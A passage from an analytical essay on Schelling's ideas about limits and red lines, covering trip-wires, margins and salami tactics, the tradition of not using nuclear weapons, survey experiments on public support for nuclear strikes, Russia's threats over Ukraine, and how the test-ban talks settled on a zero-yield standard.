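Altman took a similar view in slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company. He wrote that trip-wires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, and that clear declarations are not a complete solution. But he warned that deploying a trip-wire can provoke the other side, that allied troops may not be enough, and that American troops may not be worth the risk. Maass has less confidence in threats to retaliate afterwards and prefers forces that can slow the attacker down. On this view, the battalions that NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states are most useful if they strengthen local defences.

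Arms control has rough equivalents of both approaches. A treaty can attach an agreed penalty to a breach, or it can require parties to dismantle equipment so that a breach takes longer. The penalty does not need to be large. If a response leaves the defender 10 worse off instead of 40 and still stops the slicing, it is worth making at the first slice past an arbitrary number, even at p = 0.1, because 14.5 is more than 10. Schelling gave an example of such pressure from 1945, when French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. Instead of trying to expel them by force, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it withdrew, and it did.

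France depended completely on those supplies, so few other penalties will work as well. At p = 0.1, a response that involves a loss of 10 has to succeed about 70 per cent of the time to be worth making. Somebody must also establish that a breach took place. If that depends on an uncertain measurement, as it did with the yield of underground nuclear tests, the automatic penalty leaves in place much of the discretion it was meant to remove.

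### Unpredictable responses

A defender that can't respond to every breach can respond to some of them without warning. Schelling suggested that a country without reliable trip-wires might get a similar result from "an occasional booby trap placed at random". By this he meant a reputation for sometimes reacting to things it could have ignored.

Suppose the defender has a one in ten chance of responding to each slice. A challenger that takes twenty slices has a 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, chance of completing them all. If it takes three large slices instead, its chance is 73 per cent. Random responses therefore work best against thin slicing, which is also the tactic that defeats a defender who weighs each step separately.

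The drawback is that the defender has to carry out these responses. By its own estimate, it would be giving up 40 to save 14.5, and its legislature and allies will ask why this breach matters when it ignored the last nine. A treaty partner may also object that the response punished an honest mistake, and conclude that compliance offers little protection. Between nuclear powers, a reputation for unreasonable reactions is itself dangerous. The method looks better suited to surprise inspections or small trade penalties than to military force.

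### A margin for error

Another remedy is to set the limit below the point where real danger begins. In the slice model, this could mean adding a margin of four harmless steps before the twenty harmful ones. As before, p starts at 0.1 and rises after each tolerated step.

| Rise in p per tolerated step | Lost before the defender responds, no margin | Lost before the defender responds, four-step margin |
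|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 (it never responds) | 15 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0 |

The margin is valuable because it lets the defender learn about the challenger before losing anything. In the slower case, a defender who would otherwise never respond does so at the fourth harmful step.

This assumes that the defender counts every step past the formal limit as evidence. If everyone knows that the limit includes a safety margin, officials may treat early breaches as trivial, as drivers and police often treat slight speeding. In that case p barely rises, and the real limit moves to the far end of the margin, which no text specifies. A margin also forbids some harmless activity, which gives the parties a legitimate reason to ask for exceptions. A margin should work better if the lower limit is salient in its own right.

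### Activity just short of the line

A bright line may encourage a rival to do everything short of crossing it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) complained that Washington's Iran policy named only one decisive sign, enrichment above 90 per cent, and so allowed the impression that Washington would tolerate other sensitive work, such as warhead design. By late 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, according to CSIS's *A Redline for Iran?* (2021).

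How much harm this does depends on where the line lies. Suppose the original slice model had a bright line after the tenth slice. The challenger would take everything up to the line, and the defender would lose 50, compared with nothing if the line were at the start and 100 if there were no line. The challenger would stop there because responding to the eleventh slice would save the defender 5 + 0.8 × 45 = 41, which is enough to provoke a response. If the line came one slice later, responding to a crossing would save only 37, and the defender would not respond. A later line therefore gives more away and is less worth defending. This is an argument for drawing the line early, and the objection is strongest when the parties cannot agree to do so.

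A state usually stays just short of a qualitative limit by preparing for the forbidden act or finding a substitute. It can design a weapon without building one, or use a material it may lawfully keep for other purposes, as Syria did with chlorine. Moving the line does not help much, because the state is changing the type of activity, not its amount.

In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argued that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb had focused too much on setting a red line. Lebovic saw the same preference for tangible indicators in Cold War debates, whose participants counted weapons and loopholes but neglected Soviet aims. The slice model supports this criticism because the defender's choice depends on p, which depends partly on the rival's aims. A treaty can require parties to declare certain preparations and open them to inspection without banning them. This gives the defender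 a chance to learn about the rival's aims while enough is still at stake to make a response worthwhile.

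## Why has the line against using nuclear weapons held?

No treaty binding the nuclear powers forbids them to use nuclear weapons in war, yet none has done so since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This tradition of non-use is the longest test of Schelling's claim that rivals can keep to a limit on a kind of act without negotiating it. The tradition also survived a deliberate attempt by the American government to end it in the 1950s.

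### How the line formed

Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), begins its account with the Korean War. In the summer of 1950 the North Korean army drove American and South Korean troops into a pocket around the port of Pusan, and it looked as if they might be unable to hold out or evacuate by sea. The landing at Inchon that September ended the emergency. After Chinese armies entered the war, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use the bomb. The United States did not use it, then or in the long war of attrition that followed.

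Schelling did not recall American officials or the public worrying much at the time about how using nuclear weapons again would affect a future tradition of non-use. The weapons had gone unused for only five years, so there was hardly a tradition to protect.

By 1953 the line against using nuclear weapons was already strong enough that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected to it. In February he told the National Security Council that the United States should "break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons, and in October that it must "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper that described nuclear weapons as "available for use as other munitions". In March 1955, during the crisis over Quemoy, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use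 a bullet or anything else".

Schelling thought these statements were more exhortation than policy. A tacit convention can be harder to abolish than a written one because it exists in people's minds, where a president can't repeal it by announcement. To end the convention, Dulles needed an actual use of nuclear weapons that allies would accept. He may have hoped for one in 1954, when American officials discussed dropping three small atomic bombs to save the French garrison besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. McGeorge Bundy, who later became Kennedy's national security adviser and wrote a history of these decisions, suggested that Dulles wanted to set a precedent as well as save the garrison.

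Quemoy was a better opportunity to cross the line. Firing short-range nuclear weapons at an invasion fleet, with no civilians nearby, would have been about as defensible as a nuclear attack can be, and Schelling thought Eisenhower might have authorised it. But China did not invade, and the line held through the 1950s partly because Dulles never had a suitable occasion to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson disagreed with Eisenhower, who had judged nuclear weapons by what they could do to a target. Their Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, wanted NATO to build expensive conventional forces so that it would depend less on nuclear ones. In September 1964 Johnson declared, "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another." He added that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Johnson treated the 19 years without nuclear use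 as something valuable that a single use would destroy, whatever it achieved on the battlefield.

Later wars strengthened the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did Israel in 1973, Britain in the Falklands in 1982 or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Schelling asked whether the tradition would have recovered from an early break. He wondered whether Nixon would have been so reluctant in Vietnam if Truman had used the bomb in Korea, and whether Israel would have held back when Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal if Nixon had used it in Vietnam. He thought nobody could know. Another attack might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima or persuaded soldiers that small nuclear weapons win battles.

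### Why small weapons got no exemption

Around 1960 the American army was preparing to field the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that a few soldiers could fire from a tripod or a jeep. Its yield was between 10 and 20 tonnes of TNT. The most powerful conventional bomb in the American arsenal today yields about 11 tonnes, so by blast alone the two weapons would fall in the same category.

Schelling had heard two explanations for why a nuclear weapon's size made no difference. Some people thought it self-evident that anything nuclear belonged in a separate category, and saw no point in discussing it. Others gave the argument of Appendix A, that once a small weapon had been used, there would be no natural stopping place before larger ones. Some of them added that armed forces need discipline, and that a general with permission to use a few nuclear weapons would soon ask for more.

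The neutron bomb tested this reasoning, because its supporters could present it as the more humane weapon. It is a small device whose burst of neutrons kills people at distances where the blast and heat are fairly mild, so it does less damage to buildings. Specialists argued over the idea in the early 1960s, and a public dispute broke out when the Carter administration considered producing it. Opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use such a weapon where they would never use an ordinary nuclear one, and that this would weaken the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. Schelling considered their argument valid, though he left open whether it should have been decisive.

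He also said that the protests had kept the bomb from being built, but President Reagan ordered its production in 1981. The United States stored the warheads at home and, because of the opposition, never deployed them in Europe, where it had meant to use them.

The same dispute continues over current weapons. Crews can set the American B61-12 bomb to several yields, from 50 kilotons down to 0.3, about 2 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. At the end of 2019 the US Navy began to deploy a low-yield warhead on submarine missiles. Its supporters argued that Russia might otherwise fire one small nuclear weapon and expect the United States not to respond because it had only large ones. They may be right that the warhead helps deter a first use, but a weapon designed to make retaliation believable also makes a first use easier to contemplate.

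Schelling himself did not regard the line as absolute. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 he sent President Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if the United States had to. He wanted "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", in which the message to Moscow would matter more than the target. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, takes this to include a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought the plan had no end point. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to strike first with everything it had. This criticism applies Schelling's own reasoning about stopping places to his proposal.

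Gavin also quotes a passage from *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling imagined a coercive attack on China and wrote that the issues at stake might equal or "exceed in seriousness the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions". So in the 1960s Schelling saw the tradition as very valuable, but thought a government might still choose to give it up.

### Four explanations

Schelling explained non-use as a convention that leaders keep because they expect a first use to remove the only limit everyone recognises. His most original evidence was Soviet spending. Throughout the 1960s Moscow officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent large sums on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there. The spending made sense only if Soviet planners thought both sides might observe the line. Schelling called this arms control, though neither side had acknowledged it.

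Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argued that the line has held mainly because of moral revulsion. American officials openly debated using the bomb in Korea, but by the Gulf War of 1991 they hardly considered it. On her account, a nuclear attack no longer seems a legitimate option, so leaders don't even weigh it up. Dulles's complaint is good evidence that other people felt such an inhibition, but it also shows that he, as Secretary of State, did not. Schelling doubted that the inhibition would have held in 1991 if Iraq had used chemical weapons on American troops with devastating effect. He thought the temptation to reply with battlefield nuclear weapons, which American forces knew how to use, would have been strong.

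T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), preferred "tradition" to "taboo" because nuclear states still plan for first use, which they would hardly do if it were truly taboo. He emphasised reputation, arguing that a government that used nuclear weapons against a weaker opponent would shock its allies, encourage other states to acquire the bomb and set a precedent that others might use against it. Attlee's visit is an early example of pressure from an ally.

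The last explanation makes do without any norm. Leaders may have feared retaliation, found nothing worth hitting, or never faced a bad enough emergency.

| Explanation | Why leaders hold back | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | They see no other line that would hold | Small weapons got no exemption | There was no established convention in 1950 |
| Moral taboo | They find nuclear use abhorrent | Officials stopped discussing it as an option | Some leaders plainly did not share the feeling |
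| Reputation and tradition | They expect condemnation and imitation | Allies lobbied Washington over Korea | Foreign publics may not condemn it |
| Deterrence, poor military use or luck | They fear retaliation, gain little or escape the test | The superpowers never fought each other directly | Nuclear states lost or nearly lost wars to opponents without the bomb |

Fear of retaliation would have been enough to produce the long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, so that peace doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Wars against states without nuclear weapons are more informative. The entries below are rough judgements.

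| War | Nuclear-armed side | Might someone have retaliated with nuclear weapons? | Suitable military targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | Possibly, the Soviet Union | Some, when Chinese troops massed |
| Vietnam, to 1973 | United States | Possibly, the Soviet Union or China | Few |
| October War, 1973 | Israel | Possibly, the Soviet Union | Yes, the Egyptian bridgeheads |
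| Falklands, 1982 | Britain | No | Few |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet Union | Unlikely | Few |

No single war rules out every other explanation for why nuclear weapons were not used. Argentina had no nuclear ally to deter Britain, but Britain won without needing the bomb. The Soviet Union was losing in Afghanistan, and the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war over it, but scattered guerrillas make poor targets. The same was true in Vietnam, where a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that tactical nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained some. Israel had excellent targets in 1973, in a desert with few civilians, but it had to consider how the Soviet Union might respond.

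A sceptic therefore needs a different reason for each war, while a shared inhibition could explain them all. This is weak evidence for some kind of norm, since the five different reasons may all be true. Afghanistan is perhaps the most suggestive case. Poor targets explain why Soviet generals would have rejected a nuclear attack after studying it, but Schelling never heard or read any public discussion of the possibility, and he thought that using nuclear weapons there "wouldn't even have been thought of".

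Luck is hard to rule out, even after 81 years without nuclear use. The novelist C. P. Snow was clearly wrong in 1960 when he called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically cut their arsenals. But suppose the chance of nuclear use had been the same every year since 1945. If it was 5 per cent, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.95^81, or under 2 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would be 19 per cent, and at 1 per cent it would be 44 per cent. The record is good evidence against a high annual risk, but it is compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

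Convention and moral taboo are hard to tell apart as explanations, because under either one leaders would refuse to use nuclear weapons. They differ most over a use that harms no civilians, such as a nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea. Someone who objects to mass killing should mind this no more than a torpedo, while someone who wants to preserve the tradition of non-use should object almost as strongly as to a bomb on a city, since either would end it. Advocates of small nuclear weapons have proposed such harmless-looking uses since the 1950s, and no government has tried one. This favours convention, or at least a taboo against anything called "nuclear" more than against the suffering.

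### What the survey experiments found

If ordinary people felt a moral taboo, they should refuse nuclear weapons even when these offer a clear advantage. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested this on a national sample of Americans. Respondents read that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the site. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. The experimenters concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, based mostly on practical considerations. Opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies, which is much closer to Schelling's convention than to Tannenwald's taboo.

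*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) gave survey respondents a scenario resembling Truman's choice in 1945. In it, Iran has attacked the United States and more than 10,000 American troops are dead. The president can invade, which would probably kill another 20,000, or try to force a surrender by bombing an Iranian city. Each respondent read about either a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, one that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

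*How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that respondents preferred the invasion to the nuclear strike only when the strike would kill 2 million. In every version, at least 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike, even if they would not have chosen it themselves. Another group could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's Supreme Leader in place as a spiritual figure without political power. The deal attracted 41.1 per cent and the nuclear strike 40.3 per cent, so a large minority wanted the strike even when it was not needed to end the war.

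The most recent version is by Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. In autumn 2024 they put variations of the Iranian scenario to 2,957 American adults online, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They varied how many American troops would die if the ground war went on.

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Preferred a strike killing 2 million civilians |
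|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Even when only 100 troops were at risk, more than 20 per cent chose a nuclear strike. The answers also depended on temperament. People who favoured harsh policies at home, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who favoured few or none of them. Once Slovic and colleagues accounted for these views, most of the gap between Republicans and Democrats disappeared.

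Another result bears on the dispute about low-yield weapons. Among people who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent chose it. When the experimenters added a second target, where the bomb would kill 100,000, total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40.0 per cent. Nearly one in five of those who had preferred the ground war changed their minds, and one called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one raised support only from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. Opponents of the neutron bomb had predicted something like this. The experiment varied the number of deaths, not the type of warhead, but a president choosing from a list of options might well reason the same way.

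### How far can we trust the surveys?

Small changes in survey wording make a large difference to support for using nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iranian experiment in 2020. According to an account reprinted in Iran Daily, support fell dramatically when they slightly changed the format of the question, especially when they first prompted people to think about the ethics or legality of attacking civilians. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* summarises another experiment, which found that vivid detail about the effects of a nuclear attack also lowered support.

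Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complained that invented scenarios leave out real political stakes. The American war with Iran in 2026 allows a partial check. In a poll reported in the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*, Americans were reluctant to risk ground troops, as the experiments assume, but they were also troubled by moves that would increase Iranian civilian casualties. The comparison is loose because the war in the experiments starts with an Iranian attack and is already killing thousands of Americans.

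Some survey questions draw much more restrained answers. In a 2025 UMass Amherst survey of Americans with military training, 62 per cent supported allowing nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans. Support for limits on launch authority had risen in every category since July 2024. Many people seem to accept a general rule against first use but would make an exception when they picture American soldiers dying, so they treat it as an ordinary rule rather than a taboo.

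### Does weak public aversion matter?

A convention against using nuclear weapons depends on leaders expecting that a first use would change what other leaders do, whether or not anyone finds the weapons repugnant. The experiments measure what private citizens would prefer in one war, and hardly any measure what those citizens think Russia or China would do in the next. The review essay *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) goes further and argues that the survey literature rests on theoretical mistakes that make it a poor guide to past or future non-use.

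History also suggests that the line can hold without public revulsion. Preble reports polls in which 53.5 per cent of Americans in November 1945 backed the decision to drop both bombs, and another 22.7 per cent wished that Truman had quickly dropped many more. Five years later, Truman did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. By 2015 those figures had fallen to 28.5 and 2.9 per cent, but much of this shift in moral opinion came after the tradition of non-use had begun.

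Public opinion still matters. In an experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), British parliamentarians and American and British government employees read scenarios with different levels of public support for a nuclear strike. Public support influenced whether they thought leaders would order a strike, and it made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible. Officials who read that another country's voters would approve of a nuclear strike may therefore think one more likely, even before anyone's moral views change. The 59 per cent who would approve after the fact are also worrying, because the public could not be relied on to object if a president wanted to cross the line.

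Evidence about foreign publics is a bigger problem for Paul's explanation than for Schelling's. According to the abstract reprinted in National Affairs' *Trigger Warning*, Schwartz (2024) found high support for nuclear attacks even when foreign countries carry them out. American policymakers had long assumed that foreigners, including allies, would be appalled. A government that used nuclear weapons would presumably still face sanctions and frightened neighbours, but it might face less public condemnation than Attlee's generation expected.

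### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine has tested the line more severely than anything since the Cold War. On 24 February 2022 President Putin warned that anyone who interfered with the invasion would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he ordered his strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, describes immediate and almost universal pushback. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the order. Russian officials soon denied that they planned to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began to cite the conditions in their own published doctrine. Their need to explain themselves suggests that Russia did not regard nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons. In November 2024, however, Moscow widened those conditions, so the doctrine is a restraint that Russia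 can loosen.

Russia has not used nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none of its own and no treaty ally bound to defend it. This restraint may be further evidence for a norm, but there are other possible explanations. Washington had warned Moscow of severe consequences, and NATO could have answered a nuclear attack with conventional force. A nuclear strike might also have achieved little against a dispersed army. Zhou (2026) argues in *Russia's grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons* that the world's largest arsenal has not helped Russia on the battlefield.

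Russian leaders drew lesser red lines around various kinds of Western help and Ukrainian attack, and Kyiv has crossed one after another, as Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn pointed out in Nowa Europa Wschodnia in November 2026. These lines were easy to cross one step at a time because they were vague and numerous, and each new weapon or target differed only a little from the last. The line between conventional and nuclear war, which every party could recognise, has held. Schelling would have predicted roughly this contrast, although crossing the nuclear line would also have been far more dangerous.

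It is still uncertain whether Russia's nuclear threats have weakened the tradition, but they have certainly lost some of their effect. ForUA's *Ядерний шантаж РФ втрачає силу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes Western governments as reacting less sharply than in 2022, even when the Kremlin spoke of using its whole arsenal to defend Kaliningrad. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) concludes that Putin wants to bully and coerce but does not want a nuclear war. Each threat that passes without a nuclear attack adds to the record of non-use. Dulles faced the same problem in 1955. In Schelling's judgement, the taboo would have become permanent if the United States had left its nuclear weapons unused while China conquered Taiwan. A leader whose threats are losing credibility can accept the loss or try to restore credibility by carrying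 out a threat.

Slovic and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that restraint in Korea and Vietnam depended on vivid memories of Hiroshima and fear of escalation, both of which have faded, and that phrases such as "low-yield options" make nuclear use easier to discuss as ordinary strategy. Their experiments can't show a decline, because nobody ran the same survey in 1960. But fading memory could expose a weakness in Schelling's convention. If a country used one small weapon against a military target and gained from it, other governments would know that the old line had failed, and the next limit would have to be based on the number of weapons, their yield or their targets.

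## Why did the nuclear test ban settle on zero?

Governments have already tried limiting the yield of nuclear tests, though not of weapons used in war. The 150-kiloton cap of 1974 and the complete ban of 1996 are the closest comparison between a numerical threshold and a qualitative limit, because Washington and Moscow signed both and both cover testing.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set the cap, in July 1974, but for many years neither ratified it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit anyway. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to any single explosion for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal. Without that treaty, either side could have tested a larger weapon and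 claimed that the explosion was for peaceful purposes.

The limit did constrain them. Both countries had carried out many larger tests in the previous decade, according to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House document. But nothing about the number 150 made it a natural place to stop. Supporters of arms control thought it much too high, while sceptics thought it would freeze a Soviet advantage in high-yield warheads, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* recounts.

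Weapon designers could not be sure of staying below the limit. During the negotiations, the Soviet side pointed out that a device expected to yield 145 kilotons might turn out more powerful. The two sides agreed to tolerate one or two unintended breaches, according to the Nuclear Museum. This allowance was sensible, but it meant that a test slightly over the limit would not by itself prove bad faith.

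Measurement was a bigger problem. The United States estimated Soviet yields mainly from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The State Department put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, with 95 per cent confidence, for tests near 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton test could therefore produce an estimate anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons, and one test in twenty would produce an estimate outside that range. The table shows what this implies if the estimates scatter evenly around the true yield on a logarithmic scale.

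| True yield (kilotons) | Chance that the estimate exceeds 150 | Chance that the estimate exceeds 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.5% | Almost none |
| 100 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 79% | 13% |
| 300 | 97.5% | 50% |

A country that always tested exactly at the limit would seem to break it half the time. Over twenty such tests, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one estimate above 300 kilotons. Critics cited such errors as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. But large violations were hard to hide for long, even with the same margin of error. A 300-kiloton test would pass as 150 or less only one time in 40, and two such tests would both pass only one time in 1,600.

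These calculations assume that the errors are random and therefore average out over many tests, but a systematic error would not average out. In the 1980s the Reagan administration called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that such charges came from a failure to allow for geology. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from a distance than the same explosion in Nevada.

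A small difference in seismic magnitude can produce a large error in estimated yield. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and that the geology of the Soviet site makes a test register 0.3 higher than a Nevada test of the same yield. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula will overestimate the Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful 150-kiloton test will then look like one of about 380 kilotons.

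By the late 1980s, statistical studies of Soviet tests had concluded that Moscow was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a wider test ban had misrepresented measurement uncertainty as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring. Washington and Moscow renegotiated the verification rules between 1982 and 1990, and the new procedures helped change American views of Soviet compliance.

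The 150-kiloton limit was arbitrary, yet it held for well over a decade, mostly without a treaty in force, which counts against a strict reading of Schelling. It may have held partly because it restricted little, since both sides could go on developing new warheads below the limit. It also reassured each side much less than actual compliance warranted.

### How small is "none"?

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, began work on a comprehensive ban. All the participants agreed that it should have no yield threshold, according to Arnett, writing for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. But they were far from agreeing on whether to allow hydronuclear experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material until it starts a chain reaction that releases very little energy. Like Schelling's child at the water's edge, they accepted the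 rule but disputed what it prohibited.

The five recognised nuclear powers privately discussed what the treaty should permit, under the heading "activities not prohibited". Rebecca Johnson's history of the talks, *Unfinished Business*, published by UNIDIR, gives the explosive yield each wanted to allow, in equivalent weight of TNT.

| Country | Yield it wanted to permit | Multiple of the American figure |
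|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | 1 |
| Britain | About 45 kg | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tonnes | 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tonnes | 56,000–167,000 |
| China | Officially none, but perhaps 500 tonnes if there had to be a threshold | 278,000 |

ADST (2016), an American diplomatic oral history archive, gives slightly different figures, with Russia and France both seeking between 10 and 200 tons and the Americans asking for a "whisper" of four or five pounds.

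Washington's figure of 1.8 kilograms came from a safety standard for warheads. American designers called a warhead "one-point safe" if a bullet strike or a fall had less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. The Clinton administration treated that amount as zero and did not consider it a threshold. The figure therefore had a basis other than its position on the scale of yields, but only weapon designers would recognise it.

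Britain and France also wanted an exception based on circumstances instead of size, which would let nuclear powers conduct an occasional safety test, perhaps every five or ten years. The other three nuclear powers and the states without nuclear weapons objected because nobody could verify that a government was not using such tests to improve its designs. Britain and France withdrew the idea in April 1995.

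### Why no number would do

Tests of a given yield were more useful to some countries than to others. American scientists were thought to be able to learn a lot about weapon design from experiments with yields of only 1.8 kilograms, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks. China feared that it lacked the technology for such small tests, according to another Acronym Institute report, so it wanted to ban any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy". France had not yet perfected its computer simulations and needed larger explosions to gather data for them. Each government preferred a limit that suited its own weapons program, and this kind of conflict disrupted focal points in the laboratory experiments.

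Splitting the difference between 1.8 kilograms and 300 tonnes would not have helped much, because two fair ways of doing it give answers that differ by a factor of about 200. The ordinary average is 150 tonnes. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which specialists usually use to plot yields, is about 735 kilograms.

The word "small" was also unclear. Goldblat (2021) recalls that some negotiators took it to mean a few kilograms of high explosive, and others as much as several hundred tons, more than the yield of certain battlefield nuclear weapons. In June 1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a threshold of 500 tonnes, at least 25 times the yield of the Davy Crockett. Robert Bell, a National Security Council official who had earlier favoured 1,000 tonnes, saw 500 as a way to end the dispute.

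Outside experts made that position harder to defend. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at an American environmental organisation, calculated that tests of 100 to 200 tonnes would let a country study fusion and partly check new designs for the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. States without nuclear weapons concluded that the nuclear powers meant to keep developing their arsenals under a ban that would fully bind only other countries. Opposition to any threshold hardened at a meeting on 27 June 1995.

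### August 1995

Two weeks before that meeting, President Jacques Chirac had announced that France would resume testing in the South Pacific, with up to eight explosions. Protesters demonstrated at French missions around the world, and shoppers boycotted French wine. In the United States, campaigners gathered over 35,000 letters and messages in favour of a zero-yield ban, and 137 members of Congress signed letters to President Clinton. On 4 August the administration published a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. The report found that tests below a kiloton would improve the safety of existing weapons only slightly.

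France was the first to accept zero. On 9 August a Foreign Ministry spokesman told an American radio programme that France would accept the wording Australia had proposed in March, which is now in the treaty. When the interviewer asked whether this meant zero and ruled out hydronuclear tests, the spokesman confirmed "zero". The French ambassador told the conference the next day that France wanted a truly comprehensive ban. On 11 August Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

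Britain had little choice but to follow in September, since it had no test site of its own and relied on Nevada. China accepted the Australian wording in March 1996, provided the treaty allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. Russia was furious at the other powers' decision and did not formally agree until May.

Clinton's commitment came with six conditions, including generous funding for the weapons laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and a right to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify a crucial weapon as safe or reliable. Russia later issued a very similar list. These conditions let each government accept zero without being confident that it could do without tests forever.

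Salience probably helped zero win public support, since thousands of people would be unlikely to write to the White House demanding a limit of 45 kilograms instead of 10 tonnes. Zero also let governments without nuclear expertise join the argument, and it was the only limit that gave no nuclear power a special exemption. But Clinton and Chirac were also responding to public anger, new technical advice and the promise of money for alternatives to testing.

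A small threshold might have succeeded a year earlier. In July 1994, according to UNIDIR, many negotiators would have accepted hydronuclear experiments to secure a ban before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal in 1995. The nuclear powers missed that chance because they could not agree on a number, and the lack of a salient one probably mattered most at this point.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

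The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". The zero-yield standard comes from the negotiating record and from what the nuclear powers declared in 1995 and 1996. At first, four of the five powers avoided a definition because they wanted room for small tests. After they accepted zero, they still had reasons to leave the term undefined.

In June 1995 India proposed defining the ban to cover any release of nuclear energy that results from compressing fissile or fusion material. This would have banned hydronuclear tests, but also laboratory fusion research, in which lasers or similar devices compress tiny pellets of fuel. India itself wanted to do such research. Drafters would have needed exceptions, and each exception would have given the parties something new to dispute.

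The nuclear powers instead draw the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction. When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, 1,000 fissions lead to 900, then 810, and after 100 generations the reaction has died out. If k is 1.1, each original fission leads to almost 14,000 in the hundredth generation, and the number keeps rising until the material blows itself apart. The zero-yield standard forbids a test in which k reaches 1.

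| Experiment | What happens | Does the ban allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | No nuclear material is involved | Yes |
| Subcritical experiment | Explosives compress plutonium, but k stays below 1 | Yes |
| Hydronuclear experiment | k exceeds 1, but the design keeps the yield very small | No |
| Full weapon test | k exceeds 1 and the device releases a large amount of energy | No |

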